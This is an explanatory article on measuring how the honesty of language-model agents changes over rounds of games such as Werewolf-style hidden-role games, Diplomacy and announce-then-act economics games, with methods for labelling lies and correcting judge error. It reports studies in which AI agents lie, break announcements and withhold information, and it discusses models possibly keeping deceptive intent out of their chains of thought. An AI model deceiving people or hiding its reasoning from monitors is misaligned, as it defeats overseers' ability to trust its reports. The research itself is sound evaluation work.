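# Measuring how the honesty of language-model agents changes during a game

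## What honesty drift in a game is

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model takes actions as well as writing text. On each turn, the model reads a description of its situation and replies with a message, a move or both. Researchers who study deception often have several agents play a game together, because the game's software records what happened and what each agent could see, and they can check the agents' statements against that record. If the game runs over several rounds, they can also study whether an agent's conduct changes. Honesty drift is a rise or fall in an agent's rate of honest behaviour between earlier and later rounds of the same episode. An episode is one complete play of a game.

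### Truthful, honest and deceptive

The word "honest" in that definition is ambiguous, as an invented game shows. Five players search a house for a key, which is in the kitchen. Ada sees the key there but tells Ben and Dov that the kitchen is empty. Ben believes her and repeats this to Eve. Cleo has also seen the key but says nothing, although the others need to know. Dov believes Ada too, but he wants to send Eve the wrong way, so he tells her that the key is in the kitchen.

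| Player | Truthful? | Honest? | Deceptive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | no | no | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Cleo | no statement | no statement | yes, by withholding |
| Dov | yes, by accident | no | he tried, but Eve now has a correct report |

A truthful statement matches the actual state of the game. An honest statement matches what the speaker believed or had observed, whether or not it is true. Deceptive behaviour means saying or withholding something so that another player is left with a false or incomplete picture. *Truthful AI* (2021) defined truthfulness and honesty for AI systems, and called a system "undeluded" if it believes only (or almost only) true things.

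Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave truthfulness and honesty an exact form. Let $X$ be the thing in question, here the room that holds the key. The answer $x$ is truthful if and only if $X = x$. It is honest if and only if $x$ is the agent's own best guess, that is, if for every other possible answer $x'$

$$\Pr_A(X = x \mid o) \ge \Pr_A(X = x' \mid o),$$

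where $\Pr_A$ stands for the agent's own probabilities and $o$ for what it has observed. An agent that puts 60% on the kitchen and 40% on the bedroom answers honestly when it names the kitchen, and if its probabilities are sound it will still be wrong four times in ten. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, the two notions coincide for an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess correctly. So the gap matters most where agents know little, which is the normal condition of players in a game with secrets.

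The distinction between honest and true statements matters even more over several rounds, because false reports spread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten agents each make one statement per round. In round 1, one agent lies and nine tell the truth. In round 2, the liar repeats the lie and four agents who believed it pass it on. The share of true statements has dropped from 90% to 50%, while the share of honest ones has stayed at 90%. A listener deciding whether to act on the next report cares about the share of true statements. The truthfulness prior, the probability that a statement will be true before anyone has checked it, is an estimate of that kind. Honesty drift is a change in the share of honest statements, so this example shows no drift.

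All this assumes some account of what an agent believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test that compares a model's statements with its beliefs and its beliefs with the facts, treats a belief as a consistent internalisation of facts that guides the model's answers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Games partly avoid this problem because the software supplies each agent's observations. A researcher can therefore compare a statement with what the speaker had seen, without having to decide what the model believed, if it believed anything.

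Deception is broader than lying. No definition of lying is universally accepted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes, but on the common one a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. By that definition Dov lied, although what he said was true, and Cleo did not, because she made no statement. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as deceptive if it neither shares private information that the others need nor uses it to help them, so Cleo was deceptive by its definition. The paper contrasts this with narrower definitions. One of them requires the deceiver to produce a false belief, and Dov would not count as deceptive under it. Because studies that use different definitions can report very different rates for identical behaviour, a rate means little unless its definition is given.

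### Four kinds of game

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf and Among Us, a minority of players has a secret task, typically to eliminate the others, and the majority tries to identify them through discussion and votes. O'Gara (2023), in *Hoodwinked*, built a text version for models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The players must find a key to escape a house, and one of them is a killer. After each murder, the survivors make statements in turn and then vote on whom to banish. The researcher has a log of every player's role, position and actions, so if a killer who has just struck in the hallway claims to have been in the bathroom the whole time, the researcher can tell that the claim is false. The researcher also knows who saw the murder and can therefore measure how discussion affects eyewitnesses' votes. Among players running on GPT-3 Curie, eyewitnesses voted for the real killer 82% of the time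 without discussion and 70% with it. The game has a drawback for studying honesty, because its rules give the killer a task that is hard to do without deceiving.

Announce-then-act games assign no such role. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six standard games from economics. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so anyone who orders the expensive dish shifts part of its cost onto the others. Each player has a public announcement and then privately chooses an action, and the researchers count a lie whenever the two differ. This check doesn't require anyone to interpret a message. But it detects commitment breaking (publicly announcing one action and then taking another), which can happen without any dishonesty at the moment of speaking. In the El Farol Bar game, for example, an evening out is fun only if fewer than half the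 players go. An agent may announce in good faith that it will go, hear everyone else announce the same, and sensibly stay at home. The experimenters in this one-shot study also assigned the announcements, so the agents broke promises they had not chosen to make.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, dealt with both problems in a ten-round version with five agents. Each agent first writes a private plan, then makes its own announcement, then acts. An announcement that doesn't match the plan suggests that the agent meant to mislead from the start, while a mismatch that appears only in the action suggests that it changed course. The model generates the plan as text too, so the plan is evidence of intent, not proof.

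Announcements of this sort concern the speaker's own future action, since every player already knows the rules and payoffs. Private-information games also let a researcher check statements about the world. In Four Bridges, the game of Casey and colleagues, four agents choose among four rooms. Three hold food and one is the "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents sharing one score 1 each, three or more score nothing, and anyone in the death room loses a point. The software tells only one agent which room is the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has been told. Because the researcher knows exactly what the informed agent knew and what the others did not, they can count how often that agent stays silent, which is difficult in the other designs. But the game ends after a single choice of rooms, and Casey and colleagues give each play one overall classification.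 A researcher would have to run the game over repeated rounds with memory to observe drift, and Casey and colleagues note that repetition might itself change the rates.

In shared-resource simulations, agents' actions deplete or preserve a common stock. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes one in which agents depend on a shared biosphere, can attack one another, and declare what they intend to do next turn. The researchers matched every declaration with the action that followed and sorted the pairs by type: keeping a promise of peace, carrying out a threat against the named target, threatening but not attacking, naming one target and attacking another, or signalling peace and then attacking. With these categories, a researcher can see which kind of false declaration becomes common and whether this happens as the resource runs short. The objection that an agent may have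 changed its mind applies here too.

### Cheap talk, and when lying pays

Most messages in these games are what economists call cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define it as communication that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and contains claims the listener cannot verify, but may still affect what the listener believes. A researcher with the game log can often verify those claims. Farrell and Rabin show that whether a rational player lies, and whether a rational listener ignores the message, depends on the payoffs.

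In their example, a firm called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill, and Sally knows her own ability but Rayco does not. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one is worth 0. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the undemanding one is worth 1. Rayco also wants her in the job that suits her ability. Rayco can therefore believe Sally when she states her ability, because lying would get her a job worth 0 to her. If the demanding job were instead worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability, she would always claim high ability, and her claim would carry no information.

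Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements about intentions. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. If Susan wants to dine with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests. A promise to work hard would fail both in a prisoner's dilemma where two partners earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, while a slacker with a hard-working partner earns 8 and the partner earns 5. Susan would want Roberto to believe the promise even if she planned to slack, so it is not self-signalling. She would earn more by slacking whatever Roberto did, so it is not self-committing.

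When the speaker and listener have identical interests, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists, while in a zero-sum game talk leaves both sides no better off than meaningless noise would. Many games lie between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's will, in equilibrium, reveal only a range that contains the truth, and that talk can be more informative the closer their interests are. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example of how full honesty breaks down. The true state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The listener wants to match it, while the speaker wants the listener's action to be 3/16 higher. If the listener believed every report, a speaker who saw 0 would report 1/4, since the resulting action would miss the speaker's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16.

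A killer in a hidden-role game is close to that second extreme. Four Bridges is a mixed case because the informed agent can reach the top score either by keeping its secret or by disclosing it and coordinating with the others so that it gets a food room to itself. Even so, the agent is told that its knowledge is secret and that it should maximise its score, and Casey and colleagues accept that dishonesty is a rational strategy there.

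Game theory provides a benchmark for the agents' behaviour but predicts it poorly. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than the theory implies they should. Language models can depart from it in stranger ways. In the ten-round Diner's Dilemma of *When Agents Lie*, groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke 98.4% of their announcements without exploiting one another. They announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off than they would have been in the selfish equilibrium.

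### Change within one episode

Casey and colleagues found deceptive behaviour, on their wide definition, in 6% to 100% of plays, depending on the model. That range shows a difference between models, and a model that deceives in every play need not drift at all. A change in honesty is also not drift if the agent itself has changed between measurements, for example through further training. *Evolving Deception* (2026) likewise studies how agents themselves change, following bidding agents that "self-evolve" through repeated interaction.

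During honesty drift, the model stays fixed while the material it reads grows. In the ten-round games, for instance, each agent sees all the announcements, actions and payoffs after each round. It then gives every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, which goes into its next private plan. Agents keep no memory from one play to the next. Within a play, Shi and colleagues found that honesty fell, rose or stayed flat, depending on the model and the game.

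Some notation makes this precise. Let $i$ stand for an agent and $t$ for a round, and let $y_{i,t}$ equal 1 if the agent's behaviour in that round was deceptive and 0 if it was not. One agent in one round is an agent-round; twenty plays with five agents and ten rounds give 1,000 of them. What earns a 1 depends on the study: in an announce-then-act game it is a broken announcement, while under the wide definition in Four Bridges silence can be enough. The average of $y_{i,t}$ over a set of agent-rounds is the deception rate, and one minus that average is the rate of honest behaviour. If $\bar{y}_{i,\text{early}}$ and $\bar{y}_{i,\text{late}}$ are agent $i$'s deception rates in the earlier and later rounds, its drift is

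$$(1 - \bar{y}_{i,\text{late}}) - (1 - \bar{y}_{i,\text{early}}) = \bar{y}_{i,\text{early}} - \bar{y}_{i,\text{late}}.$$

For example, if an agent deceives in one of the first five rounds and three of the last five, it goes from being honest in 80% of rounds to 40%, a drift of minus 40 percentage points. With so few rounds, this change could easily be chance, so researchers pool many episodes.

### Tendency and situation

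More data will not remove the main difficulty, which is that an observed rate mixes the agent's own tendency with the situation it is in. Write the probability of deception as

$$\Pr(y_{i,t} = 1) = f(a_i, s_{i,t}),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's tendency and $s_{i,t}$ is its situation in round $t$: its role, its opponents, the payoffs and what the others already know. The second term can dominate. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude-Opus-4.6 broke none of its announcements in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward equals the lowest effort anyone makes, and 61.9% of them in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must bear a cost or all lose.

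The situation also changes as the game goes on. In a hypothetical five-player hidden-role game, the killer deceives in every round and the others never do, so the deception rate is 20%. Once two innocent players have left, the rate is 33%, although nobody has become less honest. Tracking only the killer would avoid this problem, but a more realistic killer has little to hide before the first murder and much more afterwards, so its rate will jump even if its readiness to lie is constant. In a repeated announce-then-act game, an agent that starts breaking its word in round 4 may be responding to opponents who broke theirs in round 3. To attribute a change to $a_i$, a researcher has to compare rounds in which $s_{i,t}$ was similar, or deliberately vary parts of the situation and see which ones change the rate.

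## Deciding whether a statement was honest

To compute a drift, researchers must first decide whether $y_{i,t}$ is 1 or 0 for each agent in each round. They do this in several ways, which differ mainly in what they compare the statement with.

| Basis of the label | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The game's log | the statement was false | whether the speaker knew this; silence and misleading truths |
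| The speaker's own observations | the speaker had seen otherwise | whether it misremembered |
| The speaker's private plan | it wrote one thing in private and another in public | intentions it did not write down |
| Its answer to a later question | it takes the statement back | lies it keeps up when asked |
| A belief elicited separately | it answers differently without pressure | whether the setting changed its belief; withholding |
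| A reader's judgement | a person or a model finds the statement deceptive | whatever the reader could not know |

### Checking claims against the log

For *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a hidden-role game in the style of Among Us and a program that audits what the players say. Six agents move around ten rooms. Five of them, the Geese, have tasks to complete, and the sixth, the Duck, tries to kill them without getting caught. Walking from one room to the next takes one to three ticks, the game's unit of time. Agents see only the players and bodies in their own room and whoever enters or leaves it. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the living players speak in turn and then vote on whom to eject. The researchers ran 270 games with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 30 for each combination of a model playing the Geese and a model playing the Duck.

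The audit works as follows.

1. The game engine logs its full state at every tick. From this log the program rebuilds each agent's path, including rooms that the agent only passed through.
2. A language model (GPT-5.5) splits every meeting speech into separate claims. A claim can be about a location or route, a sighting, an activity, a suspicion or a defence of another player.
3. The program turns each time expression, such as "when I found the body", into a window of ticks.
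4. It tests the claim against the log for that window. If the claim is that Bob was in storage, Bob's path must include storage. A route needs the rooms in the right order, a sighting needs two players who could see each other, and an activity needs a matching event. No language model takes part in this step.
5. The claim gets one of five verdicts: true, false, wrong room, near miss or unverifiable. "I was there the whole time" is a near miss if the speaker was there only briefly. Unverifiable claims drop out of all the rates.

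Among the Geese, 15.1% of checkable claims about locations and sightings were false or named the wrong room. The paper's abstract attributes this figure to "the strongest agent", but in the results table it is the average over all pairings. The rates for individual models ranged from 11.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 17.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). GPT-5.5, whose crews won most often, had a rate of 16.4%.

The Geese were the innocent players and had little reason to lie. In one game, a Goose told the meeting that it had seen Diana alive in the security room and watched her leave, at a time when she was already dead. A killer might invent such a sighting to confuse the others about the time of death, but a Goose gains nothing from it, so the model more likely muddled its record of the game. Yuan and colleagues therefore call such errors spatial hallucinations and don't count them as lies.

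An agent can also make a false claim innocently by repeating hearsay, as Ben did in the key-hunting example. The program checks "Eve was in the medbay" against Eve's path, regardless of what the speaker had seen or heard. Agents in these games do rely on one another's word. For 43.4% of the crew's accusations, the accuser had no first-hand evidence, but another player had already named the same suspect in that meeting. A researcher can exclude hearsay by keeping only claims about the speaker's own movements and sightings. Those claims can still be false because of faulty memory, which may well get worse in later rounds, when an agent has a longer history to remember. The share of true claims would then fall without any change in honesty.

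The same doubt applies to the Duck. The paper defines the Duck's deception rate as the share of its checkable claims that were false, which was 22.1%. But the Duck ran on the same models as the crew and had the same partial view, so some of those false claims were probably mistakes. The audit also misses a good deal of real deception, because the program only tests claims that somebody made. The Duck's instructions advise it to mix real information with omissions, and a Duck that truthfully lists four rooms it visited but leaves out the fifth, where the body is, passes every test.

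The results also depend on how well the language model extracts the claims. A human checker agreed with both the extraction and the verdict for 199 of 200 randomly drawn claims, and in 20 speeches the extractor found 220 of the 223 claims that a human listed. These excellent figures are hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the extractor on the same transcripts of 30 games, the crew's rate of false location and sighting claims rose from 12.4% to 21.4%, and the Duck's deception rate rose from 20.5% to 30.0%. Claude extracted more claims per game (71.6 against 60.4), and evidently more of them failed the check. Yuan and colleagues stress, correctly, that the breakdown of accusations by type of evidence stayed stable, but a study of honesty depends on the rates that changed. Changing the extractor shifted the crew's error rate by more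 than the gap between the best and worst models. A researcher should therefore use one extractor throughout and be wary of comparing rates across studies.

### Reading the private plan

An agent's private plan can show whether a false statement was deliberate when the game log does not. If a killer's plan says to claim the bathroom as an alibi, the false alibi is not a memory error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) accept in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a transcript is generally easy to label when the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer, openly states an intent to deceive.

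Smith and colleagues are much less confident about transcripts in which the model's plan does not state an intention to deceive. The plan is only more text from the same model, and they point to evidence that chains of thought do not always reflect what led to the answer. A researcher who relies on chains of thought alone will label as "honest" any deception that the model did not spell out. Smith and colleagues considered such labels sound for the models of late 2025, which were much less capable when they could not reason in writing, but they expected that more capable models might learn to keep deceptive intentions out of the text.

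An explicit plan to deceive is good evidence of deception, but a harmless plan is weak evidence of honesty because an agent can deceive without writing down its intention. How often it writes down such intentions can also change during a game, and this can be mistaken for a change in honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent deceives in 30% of rounds throughout a game. Its plans mention the deception in two thirds of those rounds early in the game, but in only one third later, when the plans have become shorter. Labels based on the plans would show deception falling from 20% to 10%.

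Smith and colleagues suggest another way to investigate intent, by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. In their example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it does the same with an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. In a game, a researcher could save the state just before a killer speaks and rerun the round, changing only that the killer now knows Cleo saw it in the hallway. If the killer is trying to manage what the others believe, it should adjust its alibi. If it gives the same alibi, it may be following a stock pattern for such games. The others hear something false in both cases, so the researcher would still label the behaviour deceptive, and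 the result would affect only what they can say about intent.

### Asking the speaker, or finding out what it believes

The simplest way to learn whether a speaker meant what it said is to ask. WOLF, a benchmark built on Werewolf, has agents label their own statements. *The MASK Benchmark* tests how far such answers can be trusted. The test used prompts that pressured GPT-4o to lie, then followed each reply with a question meant to take the model out of its assigned character. The model's admissions and denials matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest.

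Asking an agent whether it lied is harder in a game, because a killer that admits to a lie while play continues risks losing. The researcher should ask in a copy of the conversation, so that the answer can't reach the other players, and should make clear to the agent there that its game is over. Even then, the agent may stay in character. Training the model to answer such questions properly can't remove this doubt. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The agent may instead have learned to give whatever answer an evaluator would rate as true.

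MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally, rather than asking about lying. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally, in three separate prompts, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts it counts as a lie. If they conflict, the model has "no belief" and cannot have lied.

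Ten prominent models of early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so evasive answers count as honest. If the benchmark were adapted to a game, the score of an agent that drifted from frank answers to evasive ones would not fall. The benchmark also deliberately excludes withholding information.

Smith and colleagues object that a neutral question may not reveal what the model believed when it made the statement being judged. In one of their experiments, they told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept to this claim under most questioning, and they conclude that the instructions had changed its belief about its own identity. If so, comparing the claim with its answers elsewhere would wrongly count it as a lie. They also doubt that every contradiction in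 MASK is an attempt to deceive. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice before assuring the President that all was well. MASK would count this as a lie, although the model may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction. MASK was meant to avoid obviously fictional settings, but when Smith and colleagues asked several models whether its prompts were plausible, the larger and newer ones said most were not.

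Some of this is easier in a game, because the agent's beliefs about where the key is can only come from the game. The researcher can copy the agent's full history just before it speaks, tell the copy that the game has stopped, and ask it a factual question, such as which room it was in at tick 12. Suppose the agent was in storage, according to the log, but told the meeting that it was in the medbay. If the copy consistently answers "storage", the statement was probably a lie. If the copy also answers "medbay", the agent probably misremembered, and its statement was honest but false. The researcher has to repeat this in each round, because an agent may learn in round 6 that something it said in good faith in round 2 was wrong.

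### Diplomacy players who marked their own lies

When the players are human, researchers can ask them to label their own statements during the game. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected such labels in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously. Players depend on alliances and usually have to betray one at some point. For every message, the sender marked whether it was truthful or a lie, and the recipient marked whether it seemed truthful. The dataset has 17,289 messages from twelve games. Senders marked about one message in twenty as a lie, but the share varies between parts of the data. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deceptive offers in Diplomacy, tested its method on 1,000 of the messages, 80 of which were lies.

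The senders' marks record what they intended when they wrote, which game logs don't contain. The marks also show how much deception a check of promises against moves would miss. *Should I Trust You?* sorted the lies into categories and found that deceptive moves, the kind it aimed to detect, made up less than 1.7% of all messages. Since about one message in twenty was a lie, deceptive moves were at most about a third of the lies.

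*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), a study of the Diplomacy-playing program Cicero, compared some of the marks with what players later did. In one exchange, Germany asks France to keep Burgundy clear. France agrees and marks the message as true, but then moves into Burgundy. The paper presents this as a sign that human annotation is not always correct, but also notes that players sometimes make a promise honestly and later decide to break it. If France changed its mind after sending the message, the mark was correct.

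The automatic check in the same paper made a plainer mistake. Turkey offered a deal on condition that Italy retreat from Serbia, and Italy replied that it would retreat if it lost its position there. The software that converts messages into formal moves read this as a promise to move *to* Serbia, and flagged a deception when Italy did not go there. Conditional promises are common in negotiation and probably become more common as alliances get complicated, so software that misreads them could make the agents' honesty appear to drift during a game.

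### Using judges and checking their work

Some studies have readers decide whether a statement was honest, as Casey and colleagues did with a panel of judges for Four Bridges. This is often the only practical way to label free conversation, especially when the question is whether a true but selective account was misleading. But a language model acting as judge can misread a message, so its task should be as narrow as possible. MASK found it unreliable to have a judge decide directly whether a statement contradicted a belief. In the method it adopted, the judge only identifies which answer each text gives, and a program compares the answers. QUACK divides the work similarly.

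Judges should not know the speaker's role. A judge who knows that the speaker is the killer may read a vague remark about the storage room as a cover story, but would accept the same remark from anyone else. In a study of drift, judges should also not know the round, because a judge who expects agents to become less honest over time can rate later statements more harshly and so produce that trend in the results. The extraction prompt that Yuan and colleagues print withholds the speaker's role, but it gives the model the speaker's name and the tick of the meeting, which shows how far the game has progressed. Removing round numbers and presenting statements from all rounds in random order helps, although a message about the third murder will still reveal the stage of the game.

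Two judges can then label the same statements independently. Their raw agreement can look better than it is when deception is rare. If two judges each call 10% of statements deceptive at random, they agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

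If two judges agree on 90% of statements and would agree on 82% by chance, their kappa is only $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$. Even high agreement does not prove that the labels are right, since two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

A person with access to the log should check a sample of the judge's labels. MASK reports 86.4% agreement between its automatic pipeline and hand labels on 150 examples. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the pipeline tends to miss lies or to flag statements that aren't lies. To correct for the judge's errors, a researcher needs its sensitivity, which is the share of deceptive statements it labels deceptive, and its specificity, which is the share of non-deceptive statements it labels non-deceptive.

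Both can change during a game, so the human-checked sample needs enough statements from every stage. For example, more honest players repeat false reports or misremember late in a game, so a judge that confuses falsehood with lying will accuse more of them. The sample also has to be large. If one statement in twenty is a lie, 200 randomly chosen statements contain about ten lies, far too few to estimate sensitivity. "Truly deceptive" here means that the human checkers considered the statement deceptive, and they face all the difficulties described above except the judge's own misreadings.

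### Correcting for label error

Let $\theta$ be the true deception rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity. The judge's observed rate $p$ has two parts, the deceptive statements it catches and the honest ones it wrongly flags:

$$p = s\,\theta + (1 - c)(1 - \theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1},$$

or in words, true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

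In a hypothetical game, agents deceive in 20% of their statements throughout. The judge's sensitivity stays at 0.8, but its specificity falls from 0.95 in the early rounds to 0.85 in the late ones.

| | Early rounds | Late rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive statements caught | 0.8 × 20% = 16% | 0.8 × 20% = 16% |
| Honest statements wrongly flagged | 0.05 × 80% = 4% | 0.15 × 80% = 12% |
| Observed rate | 20% | 28% |
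| Corrected rate | (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 20% | (0.28 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.65 = 20% |

The uncorrected labels show a rise of eight percentage points that did not happen. The early figure is exactly right, but only because the lies the judge misses and the honest statements it labels as lies cancel out. A researcher who validated the judge only on early rounds could easily conclude that no correction was needed.

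Correcting with the wrong numbers can increase the error. If the researcher pools the human checks from both stages and uses the average specificity of 0.90, the corrected rates are 14.3% and 25.7%, and the false rise grows from 8 points to more than 11. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied this problem for comparisons between two models. The denominator $s + c - 1$, called Youden's $J$, measures the judge's quality, and dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch. In a test with biology questions, one judge had a $J$ of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. A correction that assumed equal judge quality for both models could yield a confident estimate with the wrong sign there. The same arithmetic applies to early and late rounds. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*,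 apply the formula separately to each group they compare, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity, unless there is reason to assume that these are equal.

Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each side of a comparison, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. Using the same correction for both sides requires an interval for the difference that includes zero, but this is not sufficient, because a small sample will often produce such an interval even when the two values of $J$ differ.

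Fiedler's simulations favour another method, PPI++, which does not divide by $J$. It starts from the deception rate that the human checkers found in their sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the judge's rate on all statements and its rate on that sample. The multiplier is chosen to reduce the variance. In another invented example, the checkers find 18% deception in a random sample of late-round statements, while the judge flags 25% of the sample and 28% of all late-round statements. With a multiplier of 0.5, the estimate is $18 + 0.5 \times (28 - 25) = 19.5\%$. This method also needs a separate human-checked sample for each stage.

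Whichever method a researcher uses, the correction adds uncertainty. For the Rogan-Gladen estimator, Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

$$\frac{1}{(s + c - 1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{s(1-s)\,\theta^2}{m} + \frac{c(1-c)(1-\theta)^2}{r}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of statements the judge labelled, $m$ the number of deceptive statements in the human-checked sample and $r$ the number of honest ones. Take the invented game again, with 1,000 judged statements per stage and human checks of 50 deceptive and 100 honest ones in each. The standard error is 3.2 percentage points for the early rate and 5.2 for the late rate. The 95% interval for the change between them therefore runs from about −12 to +12 points, so this study could not have detected a moderate drift. About 70% of the late-round variance comes from the specificity term. The researcher would gain more from checking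 additional honest statements by hand than from having the judge label thousands more.

Specificity matters even more when deception is rare. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues analyze, 12 of 225 rapid tests, or 5.3%, were positive. Correcting for a specificity of 0.969, which other researchers had estimated from only 32 uninfected people, lowers the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Lies in Diplomacy are about as rare as positive tests were in that survey. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 40 of the lies and about 48 honest messages, so most of the messages it flags are honest.

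The formula can also give a corrected rate below zero, for example when specificity is 0.95 and the judge flags only 3% of statements. Some researchers set such values to zero, but Edwards and colleagues point out that a negative value means the assumed sensitivity and specificity are incompatible with the observed rate. In a study of drift, a negative rate in one stage is a good reason to re-examine the human checks for that stage.

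The variance formula treats all statements as independent, but statements from the same episode are not, since one early lie can shape everything said afterwards. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) addressed a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers, where a model judged whether pairs of comments made the same point. The study resampled whole papers with replacement 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. The spread of the results gave the confidence interval. For a game, the researcher would resample whole episodes. The study assumed that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs, but a researcher who measures drift should draw separate sensitivity and specificity values for the early and late rounds.

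## Choosing what to count: messages, rounds or chances to deceive

Once the statements have labels, a researcher can divide the number of deceptive ones by the number of messages an agent sent, the rounds it played or the chances it had to deceive. This choice can change which of two agents appears more honest and whether their honesty appears to drift during the game.

### Three denominators

Suppose an agent sends $M$ messages over $R$ agent-rounds, and $D$ of the messages are deceptive. It also has $O$ opportunities for some kind of deception and uses $U$ of them. The three rates are

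$$r_{\text{message}} = \frac{D}{M}, \qquad r_{\text{round}} = \frac{D}{R}, \qquad r_{\text{opportunity}} = \frac{U}{O}.$$

A listener who has just received a message needs the rate per message, since it estimates how likely that message is to be deceptive. The rate per agent-round measures how much deception the agent adds to the game each round. The rate per opportunity measures how often the agent deceives when it can. It comes closest to measuring the agent's own tendency to deceive, because it leaves out rounds in which the agent had no chance to do so.

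In an invented 20-round game with two agents, Fay talks every round, while Gus rarely speaks and rarely has anything to lie about.

| | Fay | Gus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | 20 | 4 |
| Deceptive messages | 5 | 2 |
| Opportunities | 10 | 2 |
| Rate per message | 25% | 50% |
| Rate per agent-round | 25% | 10% |
| Rate per opportunity | 50% | 100% |

Gus is the less reliable source, but Fay tells more lies. Neither description is wrong.

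The rate per agent-round equals the rate per message times the number of messages per agent-round. If Fay kept lying in a quarter of her messages but spoke only every other round, her rate per agent-round would drop from 25% to 12.5%, and a researcher who looked only at this rate would report that she had become more honest. The rate per agent-round also differs a little from the average of $y_{i,t}$, which is the share of agent-rounds with deceptive behaviour. Two deceptive messages from an agent in one round add 2 to $D$ but make $y_{i,t}$ equal to 1, and if withholding counts, $y_{i,t}$ can be 1 in a round where the agent sends no message.

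The rate per opportunity needs a separate denominator for each kind of deception. In the shared-biosphere simulation of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, 44% of declarations were dishonest when agents had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. Most of the increase came from declarations that named one target when the agent attacked another, which rose from 17% to 34% of all declarations. Backstabbing (signalling peace and then attacking) hardly changed. An agent can only backstab after signalling peace, so the denominator for backstabbing should be peaceful declarations. If, to use invented figures, 10% of declarations were peaceful and an attack followed half of those, backstabs would make up only 5% of all declarations but 50% of peaceful ones.

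### Listing every chance to break a promise

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues made an exact count of the opportunities to deceive, which was possible because their six games have few actions and known payoffs.

1. They listed every combination of announcements. The players are interchangeable, so combinations with the same numbers count once, which reduces 7,776 combinations to 252 when five players each choose a number from 0 to 5.
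2. For each combination they calculated what an agent would earn by keeping its word and what it would earn from every other action, assuming that the other players kept theirs.
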